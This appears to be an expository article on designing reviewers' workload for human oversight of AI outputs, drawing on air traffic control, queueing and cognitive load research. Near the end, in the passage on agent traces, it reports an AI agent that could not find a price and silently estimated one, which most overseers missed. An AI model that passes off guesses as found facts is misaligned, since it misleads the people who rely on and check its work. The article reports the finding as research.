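# Pacing and workload design for human review of AI outputs

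## What a reviewer of AI outputs does, and what workload means

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it, or soon afterwards. Radiologists do this with AI readings of scans, and recruiters with machine-ranked lists of applicants. Review works only if the reviewer has time to look properly, and that time has become harder to find. Tate and Yang, in *Like drinking from a firehose*, describe a typical case. Someone who knows how to prompt a generative AI tool, but may know little about the subject, produces a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes. A specialist asked for a "sanity check" then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting the report before it is fit to send out.

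AI tools have shifted work from drafting to checking. By Tate and Yang's account, the person drafting a document used to put in about 80% of the total effort and the reviewer about 20%, but now the drafter puts in less than 20%. These figures are rough impressions that accompany an account of an industry panel, not measurements, but the direction is plausible because the tools sped up drafting and left careful reading about as slow as before. For illustration, if each check takes four hours, one person producing a report every half hour would keep eight specialists busy full time. Some reviewers cope by letting problems through.

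### Reviewers and human oversight

A reviewer is a person who checks an AI output and can accept, correct or reject it, before or after it takes effect. Someone who receives a copy but cannot reject the output is not a reviewer.

Lawyers and researchers mostly use a wider term, human oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, defines it as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same seminar, adds that oversight has to be deliberate, so an organisation must assign it to particular people and train them. Under the follow-up's test, oversight succeeds if harm becomes less likely and less severe, so signing off every output is not enough if the errors go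 through anyway.

What makes an overseer effective? The seminar's answer goes back to Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, and it has four conditions:

- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the system and the situation to recognise a risk.
- *Causal power*: the person has the means to do something about it, such as overriding a decision.
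- *Self-control*: the person is in charge of their own conduct. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives being tired or drunk as ways to lose it.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly.

Too much work can damage three of these conditions. A reviewer with two minutes for a long document does not learn enough about it to see what is wrong, a tired reviewer loses self-control in the sense meant here, and one whose manager counts completed items has a reason to stop caring. The reviewer keeps causal power, because the reject button still works, and an organisation can point to that button even when the other conditions are no longer met.

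Oversight also covers two different jobs. One is checking finished items, such as a report, a diagnosis or a block of code. The item doesn't change during the review, the queue can usually wait, and the load is roughly the number of items times the minutes each one needs. The other is watching a running system, such as a fleet of self-driving vehicles, and stepping in when something goes wrong. Here the system and its surroundings set the pace. The seminar's working group on autonomous driving described a remote overseer whom the vehicles interrupt with requests, so the load fluctuates. Control-room staff face a similar pattern. Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026) interviewed six dispatchers at a German energy company for *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*. The dispatchers described long stretches of dull monitoring broken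 by sudden failures, and found the switch from calm to pressure especially exhausting.

Studies of mammogram reading are most relevant to checking finished items, and studies of air traffic control are most relevant to watching live systems. Reviewing AI agents that carry out long tasks and occasionally stop for approval falls somewhere between the two, so neither body of research fits it exactly.

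### Mental workload

Mental workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to the attention and time that person has for it. This is one of many definitions; Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) catalogued more than 60 in *Human Mental Workload* and found none that the field accepts. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Mental Versus Physical Workload*, the main split is between definitions that treat workload as a property of the task, which the worker copes with well or badly, and those that treat it as an interaction between the task and the worker's capacities. The international standard ISO 10075-1 includes both ideas, using *mental stress* for the outside influences on a person and *mental strain* for their immediate effect on that person.

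The interaction view is more useful for reviewing because a queue that is comfortable for one reviewer can be impossible for another. It also separates workload from three things that people often confuse with it.

Task difficulty is one of them. Longo and colleagues distinguish complexity, which belongs to the task, from difficulty, which is how hard a particular person finds it. Neither is the same as workload. A tangled contract clause may be difficult but impose only a moderate load on a reviewer who has a free afternoon to study it, while trivial items that arrive every five seconds can overload anyone. Surroundings also affect workload. Pupils in a noisy classroom probably have a higher workload than pupils doing the same lesson in a quiet one.

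Fatigue is a state of the person, and either too little or too much workload can cause it. Rey-Becerra and colleagues describe how underload, where a person's resources far exceed the demand, leads to *passive* fatigue through monotony, while overload leads to *active* fatigue. Fatigue in turn makes the work a heavier load. A tired reviewer has less attention to give, so the same item is harder to review at five in the afternoon than at ten in the morning.

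Time spent is the easiest of the three to record and probably the most misleading. A reviewer may do little mental work in six hours of glancing at routine outputs, yet be overloaded by ten minutes of work against a deadline. Managers often refine the measure by using utilisation, the share of working time in which a reviewer is busy. If four items arrive per hour and each needs 12 minutes, the reviewer is busy for 48 minutes of each hour. That is 80% utilisation, above the 70% ceiling that some human-factors research gives. But utilisation doesn't measure how hard the work is during the busy minutes.

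These concepts come from cockpits, control rooms and laboratories. They apply readily to AI review because a person's attention is limited whatever they are looking at, but the numbers measured in those settings apply less well. For instance, Rey-Becerra and colleagues tested their questionnaires on 96 volunteers doing a simulated control-room task, none of whom was reading generated text.

### Four outcomes of a check

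Whether a workload is too much depends on how it affects the reviewer's accuracy, which can be described with two measures, sensitivity and specificity. Each output is either wrong or sound, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it, so there are four possible outcomes: an error caught, an error missed, a false alarm (a sound output flagged) and a correct pass. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer passes.

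Signal detection theory is a branch of psychology that grew out of experiments on the senses. *Beyond detection rate* explains that, in this theory, an observer says "yes" when the evidence that a signal is present exceeds a criterion. A reviewer's results therefore depend on how well they can tell wrong outputs from sound ones and on their *decision threshold*, which is how much evidence they want before calling an output wrong.

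The standard measure of the ability to discriminate is *d′* ("d-prime"). It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong outputs flagged, F is the share of sound outputs flagged, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The formula assumes that the evidence for sound and for wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, and *d′* is the distance between their centres. (Papers on signal detection often call *d′* "sensitivity" as well, which invites confusion with the share of errors caught.)

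The invented figures below show three reviewers who each check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Correct passes | Sensitivity | Specificity | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 40 | 10 | 95 | 855 | 80% | 90% | 2.1 |
| Reviewer B | 26 | 24 | 19 | 931 | 52% | 98% | 2.1 |
| Reviewer C | 26 | 24 | 95 | 855 | 52% | 90% | 1.3 |

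B and C miss the same 24 errors for different reasons. B is as good as A at telling wrong outputs from sound ones, but requires much stronger evidence before flagging anything. C flags sound outputs as often as A does, but has become worse at seeing which ones are wrong. An organisation that counts only the errors caught cannot tell B from C, which matters because B may need different instructions or incentives, while C may need more time, a break or better information. Simple accuracy is an even worse guide. B makes the right call on 957 outputs and A on only 895, yet a person who passed everything unread would be right on 950.

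The right threshold for a job depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm, and *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that observers shift their criterion as the payoffs change. Workload can change the payoffs unintentionally. Passing an item takes one click, whereas flagging it usually means writing down why, so a reviewer who is behind schedule has a reason to want more evidence before flagging. Productivity goals that reward rapid acceptance also discourage flagging, and Gaube and colleagues list them among the things that undermine oversight.

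The theory fits some AI review closely. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applied it in two online experiments where people validated information that an AI system had extracted, and each item was more or less a yes-or-no question. The theory fits review of a 50-page report less well, because the report may contain a dozen errors of different sizes, and someone has to decide whether the unit is the claim, the paragraph or the whole document before any rate means much. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that someone also has to choose a standard of fairness before a reviewer can be right or wrong about whether an output is unfair.

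Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. A reviewer who trusts the system may raise the threshold for flagging an output, or may look at less of the evidence and so discriminate less well between good and bad outputs. Automation bias and overload can each occur without the other, since a reviewer with plenty of time can still rely too much on a system that is usually right, and an overloaded reviewer may approve work they distrust. The two can also combine. Tate and Yang worry that when expert reviewers burn out and resign, junior colleagues who trust AI content more readily will replace them and sign it off quickly.

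### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent law to demand human oversight, in its Article 14. The article covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement, so most business reports fall outside it. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

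1. understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override its output;
5. intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

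The article contains nothing about pace, time per item, number of items or workload. It does require oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, and a regulator could perhaps interpret "context of use" to include a sensible caseload. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must separately give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and "support" might include time. Still, a reviewer could have all five abilities on paper but only 20 seconds to review each case. There is no agreed test that would catch this, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a challenge to define when oversight is truly "effective". The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), has warned that simply adding a human to a decision process does not ensure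 better outcomes.

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it a few days before that. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the examples above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but separate rules cover systems meant for public authorities.

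### Four claims

The law leaves the pace of review to the organisations that run it. Managing reviewers' workload can keep them effective only if four claims are true.

1. **A range exists.** Somewhere between too little work and too much there is an effective range, a span of workload in which a reviewer's accuracy holds up. It has to be wide enough to aim for and stable enough to find again the next day.
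2. **Workload can be measured.** Managers, or the reviewers themselves, need some sign that the load is leaving the range, and they need it before errors get through.
3. **Load can be adjusted in time.** Knowing that a reviewer is overloaded helps only if someone can slow the queue, pass items to a colleague or call a break while it still makes a difference.
4. **The volume leaves room.** The outputs that need checking, multiplied by the time each one needs, must fit into the hours that reviewers can work within the range. A firm could satisfy the other three claims and fail on this one, as it would if eight specialists' worth of reports landed on one specialist's desk.

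## Whether an effective range of workload exists

Psychologists often draw the relation between workload and performance as an upside-down U. Performance is poor when a person has almost nothing to do, improves as the work picks up, and gets worse again when there is too much. The curve comes from the Yerkes-Dodson law, which usually describes arousal (how alert or keyed-up someone is), but people now apply it to workload too. If the curve holds for reviewers, their effective range of workload is the part around its peak.

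The curve predicts that accuracy falls when a reviewer has too much to check and also when the reviewer has too little. These predictions can be true or false separately. If only the overload prediction holds, effective workload has an upper limit but no lower one, and an organisation could make its reviewers more accurate by sending them less to check.

### Too much work

The "red line" of workload is the level at which performance starts to break down. *Competent, Not Necessarily Confident* (Hagl, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) places it in overload, at the point where people can no longer change their strategy to make up for demands that exceed their capacity. Researchers find the line hard to locate because its position depends on how people respond to the load as well as on the load itself.

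*Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council review of American air traffic control, describes how controllers respond to an unexpected rise in traffic by spending less time on each aircraft. They may also drop minor tasks, space aircraft further apart, keep some out of their sector or ask a colleague to take over a job. Errors become more likely once these options run out. Until then the results look fine, but the controller has less capacity left for an emergency, so a clean record doesn't show how close a controller is to running out of them.

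Reviewers can cope with a heavy workload in most of the same ways as controllers, but spending less time on each item affects their work differently. A controller can often shorten a radio exchange without making anyone less safe, whereas a reviewer who halves the time spent on a report by skimming it has probably already given up some accuracy. For reviewers, this usual way of coping may itself be the failure, and it may start well before they feel overwhelmed.

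The study by Hagl and colleagues shows how researchers set a limit in practice. Seventeen controllers at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre worked through five simulated runs of about 40 minutes, two in airspace sectors they were qualified for and three in sectors they weren't. They were less confident in the unfamiliar sectors that they could have kept going for a normal work period, with average agreement falling from 5.7 to about 4.3 on a six-point scale. Their heart rate variability, used as a sign of stress, hardly changed, and the team traced no safety event to a controller.

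The team concluded that workload had stayed within acceptable limits, meaning that average ratings were on the favourable side of the scale and heart rate variability did not change significantly. These are sensible conventions, but they don't mark the workload at which controllers begin to make mistakes. The study could not have found that point because no controller reached it.

### Too little work

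Concern about underload predates generative AI. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) noted that automation was creating jobs in which operators had a great deal of responsibility "and very little to do". Someone who signs off the outputs of an AI system that is nearly always right has a similar job.

There are two main explanations of why too light a workload might hurt accuracy. One is boredom, which lets a reviewer's attention drift to a phone or the next meeting. The other is malleable attentional resources theory, which Mark Young and Neville Stanton developed in the early 2000s from research on drivers of automated cars. They proposed that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit the demands of the task, whereas many older theories treat it as fairly fixed, so that an easy task leaves plenty to spare. On Young and Stanton's account, a reviewer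 who has coasted through 40 routine items has less attention available for a difficult one, even with plenty of time to look at it.

The explanations point to different remedies. If boredom is the problem, a disciplined reviewer who never looks away should do fine. If attention itself shrinks, even that reviewer would do worse, and mixing in some harder items should help. Driving differs from reading generated text, so the theory is only a plausible guess about reviewers.

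Records of real errors seem to support the idea that light workloads are risky. The National Research Council cites a Canadian Aviation Safety Board analysis of 217 air traffic control incidents, most of which happened when traffic complexity was low. Other studies of Canadian and American controllers had similar results.

However, these error counts don't show that low load causes errors, because they don't take into account how many hours controllers spend in light traffic. For example, if controllers spent 80% of their hours in light traffic and made 60% of their errors there, an hour of light traffic would produce fewer than half as many errors as an hour of heavy traffic. Light traffic is also common late at night and in the early morning, and the Council's review links many of the low-load errors to those hours, so sleepiness may explain some of them.

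In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), participants supervised a simulated network of unmanned vehicles that searched for, tracked and destroyed targets. An automated planner did much of the work, and the mission was deliberately long and dull. Participants were distracted for most of it and directed less attention to the task as the hours passed. Yet low workload did not necessarily lower their performance, since they did better on some measures and worse on others than participants in an earlier study with a moderate workload.

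Hart also found that participants who kept more of their attention on the task performed better, and that attention was a better guide to performance than the amount of work was. Whatever level of work the experiment required, participants found extra things to do and tended towards a similar level of busyness, well above what was required. This extra activity went with better performance at searching for and destroying targets, but it hindered the automation's tracking of them. A reviewer with too little to do might similarly start rewriting text that was fine.

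A light queue can also be tiring. The National Research Council reports that people who watch for rare events rate the mental workload as high, about the same as for solving problems or making decisions. A reviewer who passes 200 sound outputs in a row makes few decisions but may work hard to stay attentive, so "underload" is a slightly misleading name.

The evidence that too little work harms performance is weaker than the evidence that too much does. Light work makes it harder to stay attentive, but people can perform well under it, and none of these studies involved checking written outputs. An organisation should probably worry less about giving reviewers too few items than about whether they are still checking them properly.

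### Where the 70% figure comes from

The most commonly quoted upper end of the range is 70% utilisation. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse above that level. Cummings and Mitchell count time spent perceiving and thinking, as well as acting, as busy time.

A reviewer who receives 20 outputs an hour and needs 2.1 minutes for each is busy for 42 minutes, or 70% of the hour. This reviewer is at the limit despite having 18 free minutes in every hour, partly because work rarely arrives evenly. Three outputs can arrive in one minute and none in the next ten, so items wait even though the reviewer has enough time overall.

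Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, puts numbers on this. The simplest model has one reviewer who takes items in order of arrival, items that arrive at random, and checking times that vary randomly around an average (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution). The average wait before the reviewer starts on an item is then

wait = average checking time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation).

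At 70% utilisation this gives 2.1 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 4.9 minutes. The table shows what happens as more outputs arrive.

| Outputs per hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3 | 50% | 2.1 minutes |
| 20.0 | 70% | 4.9 minutes |
| 22.9 | 80% | 8.4 minutes |
| 25.7 | 90% | 18.9 minutes |
| 27.1 | 95% | 39.9 minutes |

Raising a reviewer's load from 70% to 90% of capacity adds fewer than six outputs an hour but makes the average wait almost four times as long. *Delays in Landing of Air Traffic* describes the same problem at airports, where the average landing delay rises rapidly as arrivals approach the airport's capacity.

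Reviewers may do worse than the formula predicts, since it assumes they respond equally quickly however busy they are. In a simulation with 74 participants, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings found that vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier, because the operators allocated their attention less efficiently (*Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*). Their computer model predicted the results better once it included this effect.

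### Delay is not error

The formula doesn't account for mistakes. A machine that never tired or erred would produce the same waits. This matters for one of the main sources of the 70% figure, a 1978 study by Schmidt. According to *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, by Lee, Kolling and Lewis, Schmidt measured task times in air traffic control simulations and fed them into a queueing model. The average delay per task climbed rapidly as utilisation rose from 65% to 75%.

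With 2.1 minutes per item, the simple formula gives a wait that rises from 3.9 to 6.3 minutes over that same span. A steep rise in delay is therefore expected whether or not the controller's judgement suffers. The curve gets steadily steeper, with no sudden change at 70%, so setting a limit anywhere on it means deciding how much waiting is acceptable.

For an air traffic controller, delay can quickly become error, because aircraft keep moving while they wait. Likewise, when a person monitors an AI system that acts on its own, a late intervention may be worthless. But a draft report doesn't get worse while it sits in a queue. Delay harms the review of finished items only if the reviewer hurries because the queue is growing, or if someone uses the output before it is checked.

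The missile-control experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2007) is better evidence for a threshold, because it measured performance. Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* describes how 42 US Navy personnel monitored simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight, redirected them to new targets when the situation changed, and answered a superior's questions by chat in between. Each operator controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Operators did significantly worse on three performance measures when controlling 16 missiles, and Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70% utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting a significant drop in performance.

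With only three missile counts, though, it is hard to tell whether performance dropped past a threshold or declined gradually. A gradual decline might become statistically significant only at the highest count. Cummings also found that some participants kept answering chat messages after an urgent retargeting task had appeared, although the instructions made chat the lowest priority. Those participants had lower overall scores. Utilisation would count them as busy the whole time, so it can't show whether a person is working on the right task. It would also count a reviewer as busy for an afternoon spent correcting commas in a report with a wrong conclusion.

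### An experiment without a threshold

Lee and colleagues asked whether different patterns of work and rest have the same effect when utilisation is the same, and whether strain builds up from one cycle to the next. For example, an operator can reach 70% utilisation over 20 minutes by working for 14 minutes and resting for 6, or by working for 7 and resting for 3, twice.

The participants were 28 people from the University of Pittsburgh's student community, none of whom had experience of air traffic control. Aircraft entered a simulated sector one after another, and participants had one chance to slow each one down, speed it up or leave its speed alone. One of the three choices always avoided a collision, and choosing wrongly or too late counted as an error. Each work-break cycle began with a break of 7.5 to 30 seconds, followed by 75 to 240 seconds of continuous work. With these lengths,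 every cycle ended at about 90% utilisation.

Errors increased with utilisation along a roughly straight line:

probability of error = 0.235 + 0.136 × utilisation.

This gives an error rate of 30.3% at 50% utilisation, 33.0% at 70% and 35.7% at 90%. Each extra 20 points of utilisation added about 2.7 errors per 100 decisions, both below and above 70%. This effect was small compared with the errors participants made even after a rest, when they got more than a quarter of their decisions wrong. If reviewers were like these participants, reducing their utilisation from 90% to 70% would help a little, while training or a better screen might help much more.

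Lee and colleagues found no sign that strain built up. Errors did not increase over the course of a trial, and the length of the previous cycle made no significant difference to the next one.

One reason for caution about these numbers is that utilisation is a running figure that restarts every cycle. After a 30-second break, the first 15 seconds of work count as 33% utilisation and the next 15 bring the figure to 50%. So "50%" describes someone who has just had a break, not someone who is idle for half the day, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of being busy from that of time since the last break. A straight-line fit can also miss a modest curve. Finally, no trial lasted more than 20 minutes, so we cannot infer from the absence of build-up what happens in the fourth hour of a reviewer's shift.

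The results may not conflict with the missile study. Lee and colleagues counted errors in single decisions that novices made within seconds, while Cummings and Guerlain scored how well people managed many missiles at once. Performance could drop more sharply when people must hold many things in mind than when they make one quick choice after another. Checking separate short outputs looks more like the student experiment, and supervising a dozen AI agents looks more like the missile study.

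### Limits that move with the task

Studies report different workload limits, which suggests that no single threshold holds everywhere. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports that one experienced operator could supervise the health and status of up to 15 unmanned aircraft, but could control the missions and payloads of no more than three. Both tasks might loosely be called "overseeing drones". The paper adds that the number also depends on automation, decision aids, experience, and the mission's complexity and tempo, which makes studies difficult to compare.

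An organisation deciding how many AI agents one person can watch should expect the same variation. Cummings and Mitchell offer a way to think about it. An older formula estimates how many robots one person can handle by dividing the time a robot can safely go unattended by the time it needs from the person, then adding one. For an AI agent that works alone for 18 minutes and then needs two minutes of a reviewer's attention, the formula gives 18 ÷ 2 + 1, or ten agents.

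That answer ignores the time agents spend waiting, either because several need help at once or because the reviewer hasn't noticed that one has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell add these waits to the time each robot needs. If an agent waits two minutes on average before the reviewer gets to it, the formula becomes 18 ÷ (2 + 2) + 1, which is 5.5, or five agents in practice. In their simulation, where operators supervised four unmanned aircraft, including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. The largest source of delay was operators not realising that a vehicle needed them. Predicted capacity fell by 36% even for a highly automated system that required action only in exceptional cases.

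This also helps explain why a person might struggle at 70% utilisation. Operators need the other 30% of their time to keep track of what everything is doing and to find their place after each interruption. Someone who reads one document from start to finish has less of this hidden work and might manage more than 70%, although the reading itself may be more tiring than watching a screen.

Workload limits vary between people as well as tasks, and the same person may cope by planning ahead one day but not the next. A manager who wants a ceiling would do better to find one for each kind of review, by checking how many errors reviewers catch at different loads, than to adopt 70% as a standard.

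### Reviewers who set their own pace

The queueing model applies when items arrive on their own schedule and need prompt attention. Many reviewers instead take the next item from a pile when they are ready, as readers of screening mammograms commonly do. While the pile lasts, their utilisation is close to 100% whenever they are working, so it isn't a useful measure of overload. The important factors are how long they spend on each item and when they take breaks.

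Self-pacing protects reviewers because they can slow down when tired. Even air traffic controllers have some control over their pace. The National Research Council notes that they sometimes divert aircraft into holding patterns when arrivals come too fast, accepting delays to keep their workload manageable.

But the protection depends on someone tolerating the delay. A reviewer with a target of 100 items a day does not really set the pace. Self-pacing also helps little when an AI agent stops to ask for approval while a colleague waits for the result, since each minute of careful checking holds up someone else's work. In both cases the organisation has turned a pile back into a forced queue, which puts pressure on reviewers to spend less time on each item.

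### Overload and underload on the same day

Michael Hallsworth, who writes about behavioural science, argues in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that reviewing AI output will both burden people with large amounts of verification and make them less vigilant, because the output they approve is nearly always fine. The two problems can affect the same person on the same day, and they call for almost opposite responses.

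The essay draws on a survey of 1,488 workers who use AI, by researchers at Boston Consulting Group. A high degree of oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue, and participants described a "fog" after long sessions with the tools. The survey is closer to AI review than any air traffic control research, but it measures how people feel, not how many errors they miss.

To address overload, Hallsworth suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises and protecting part of the day from oversight work. The suggestions for underload include having people practise tasks that AI has taken over. The wrong remedy could do harm. Giving a compliance officer fewer items would help during a morning of complicated cases but would make an afternoon of routine approvals even duller.

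Averages don't show this. If that officer is busy for all of a four-hour morning and 40% of a four-hour afternoon, utilisation for the day is 70%.

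## Cognitive load theory and how outputs are presented to reviewers

Two physicians with the same utilisation may be putting in different kinds of effort. Each might spend ten minutes on the same AI-written note, one thinking about the patient and the other scrolling through a transcript to find where the patient mentioned a fever. A better-designed screen would help only the second physician.

Cognitive load theory is a theory of instruction that distinguishes kinds of mental effort. It is based on the limits of working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person is thinking about at one time. John Sweller of the University of New South Wales gave the first full account of it in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988). The theory concerns how students learn, so applying it to how well reviewers catch errors is an extrapolation.

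### Why knowledge makes room

People can hold only a few new items in working memory, and only for a few seconds. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) argue in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* that these limits almost disappear for familiar material. Someone who knows a subject has organised it in long-term memory into structures called schemas, and a whole schema takes up no more room in working memory than a single item. For example, a medical student may have to keep five symptoms in mind separately, while an experienced physician sees one familiar pattern.

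Sweller originally asked why students learn so little from solving ordinary problems. Suppose a problem asks how far a car travels in one minute if it accelerates evenly from rest to 2 km per minute. A novice searches for a solution by working backwards from the goal, holding in mind the question, the figures, the gap between them and the steps that might close it. The novice may get the right answer (1 km) and still learn little, because the search used up the mental capacity needed to see the general method. Asking students to calculate whatever they can, or giving them a worked solution to study, avoids that search.

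A reviewer who has to search for evidence may be in a similar position. By the time the physician has found the right line of the transcript, they may have less attention left to judge what it means.

### Three kinds of load, or two

The theory's central idea is element interactivity, the number of things a person must consider together because they depend on one another. Students can learn a list of foreign words one at a time, but to understand grammar they have to think about several words at once.

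*Intrinsic* load comes from the interacting elements in the material and depends on what the person already knows. *Extraneous* load comes from how the material is presented. One common cause is split attention, where a reader has to remember something on one page while searching for its counterpart on another. Another is redundancy, where the reader has to reconcile two versions of the same information. *Germane* load comes from building lasting knowledge.

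Germane load has caused the most trouble. In 1998 Sweller and his colleagues treated it as a separate load that took the place of extraneous load. Suppose a lesson imposes 4 units of intrinsic load and 3 of extraneous load, and a redesign cuts the extraneous load to 1. If germane load fills the 2 freed units, the total is still 7. But many experiments found that the total fell. Sweller and colleagues therefore now use "germane" for the working memory that a learner devotes to intrinsic load, which leaves only two basic kinds of load. According to the systematic review *Generative AI and cognitive load in education*, most of the studies it covers still use the version with three.

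The educational psychologist de Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, argued more broadly that researchers often decide which kind of load was present only after seeing the results. If students report more effort and learn more, researchers call the extra load germane, and if students learn less, they call it extraneous. With this reasoning, almost no result could count against the theory.

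Studies usually measure cognitive load by asking a single question about effort or difficulty. De Jong compared two studies that used a seven-point scale. Students with the best lesson in one study rated their load at about 3, while students with the worst lesson in the other rated theirs at 2.5. The scale therefore has no agreed point at which load becomes too high. Sweller and colleagues accept that a single rating gives only the overall load, but they defend it as simple and sensitive.

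De Jong also doubted that designers can always tell which mental effort is wasted. A student who works out how a graph and a formula correspond may come to understand both better, even though the two look redundant because they carry the same information.

These criticisms matter somewhat less for reviewers than for students. A reviewer's job is to judge an output, not to learn from it, so the disputed third kind of load can mostly be ignored. What reviewers already know still matters a great deal, since guidance that helps a novice can hinder an expert. Researchers have begun to apply the theory to such work. *Assistance or Distraction?* (Yao, Han and Li, 2026), for example, uses it to study translation in which a language model offers suggestions along with its reasons. It is useful to ask of a screen how much effort the case demands and how much the layout wastes, but a questionnaire can't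 measure the two amounts separately.

### One clinical note

g-AMIE, a research system from Google, interviews patients by text without giving them medical advice. It then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient, and a physician reviews both before anything goes out. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. The note has four standard parts: what the patient reported, what the clinician measured, the likely diagnoses and the plan. On the reviewer's screen the transcript is on the left, the note is in the middle and the draft message is on the right.

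Vedadi and colleagues reproduce one of g-AMIE's real notes, which has a serious gap because the plan doesn't mention that the patient might need hospital care. Cognitive load theory helps to sort the tasks a physician has when reviewing that note.

| What the physician does | Source of the effort |
|---|---|
| Weighs the symptoms against the possible diagnoses | The case |
| Decides whether the patient needs to be in hospital | The case |
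| Searches the transcript for the words behind a line of the note | The layout |
| Reads the same finding again in the reasons for the diagnosis | The layout |
| Compares the note with the transcript for omissions and inventions | Disputed |

In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review of 21 studies, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) call the effort of checking AI output the *verification burden*. They argue that it isn't extraneous load, because it is inherent in supervising an AI. They connect it with Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the observation that automating a job creates monitoring work that may take more effort than the automation saves.

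Whether they are right depends on what counts as the task. Comparing a note with a transcript is extra work created by the AI if the task is treating the patient, since a physician who had interviewed the patient would not need to do it, but it is the job itself if the task is reviewing the AI's note. The second definition is more useful in practice because no layout can remove the need to compare as long as the physician is responsible for the result. An organisation that wants less of this work has to send reviewers fewer notes or accept shallower checks.

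But the label "verification burden" is too broad, because it covers both the physician's search for what the patient said and the comparison of it with the note. Linking each line of the note to the relevant part of the transcript would shorten the search. If managers conclude that all checking effort is inherent, they have an excuse not to fix a badly designed screen.

The missing hospital care is a different problem because the note contains no false line to check. A physician can notice the gap only by independently judging what the patient needs. Gong and colleagues warn that readers may not evaluate polished AI text critically, and a plan that looks complete makes this independent judgment especially tempting to skip. Their argument is still conceptual because none of the 21 studies measured verification burden with a validated instrument.

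### Longer notes and longer reviews

The g-AMIE study gives some evidence on whether wordy notes burden reviewers. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, and each scenario ran once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

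Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer, and Vedadi and colleagues think this was probably because the notes were wordier. They didn't test this by varying a note's length while keeping its content the same, and they collected ratings of mental effort from only seven of the reviewing physicians, after the study had ended. The extra time may reflect higher load, or the notes may have contained more worth checking. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE's notes as more complete and more readable than the clinicians' notes.

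The reviewing physicians often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting the reasons for the diagnosis. A physician might find these reasons useful while checking the diagnosis and then delete them because the medical record doesn't need them, so the deletions don't show that reading them was a waste of time. The independent raters saw no clear gain in readability or accuracy from the edits. In 93.3% of g-AMIE's scenarios the edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis, and in 21.7% they made it worse.

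Shorter notes would probably not have fixed the main weakness in these reviews, because the physicians mostly had the information they needed on the screen and didn't act on it. The raters approved of the reviewing physician's decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. The usual fault was that the physician hadn't edited the note appropriately, and the raters found too little information in just 6.7% of cases.

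### Traces of what an agent did

An AI agent that carries out a long task usually leaves a trace, a record of its plans, actions and screenshots. Traces can be very long, so giving reviewers less to read seems likely to help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies with 12 participants each.

In the first study, employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, for three tasks at once. They got a wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

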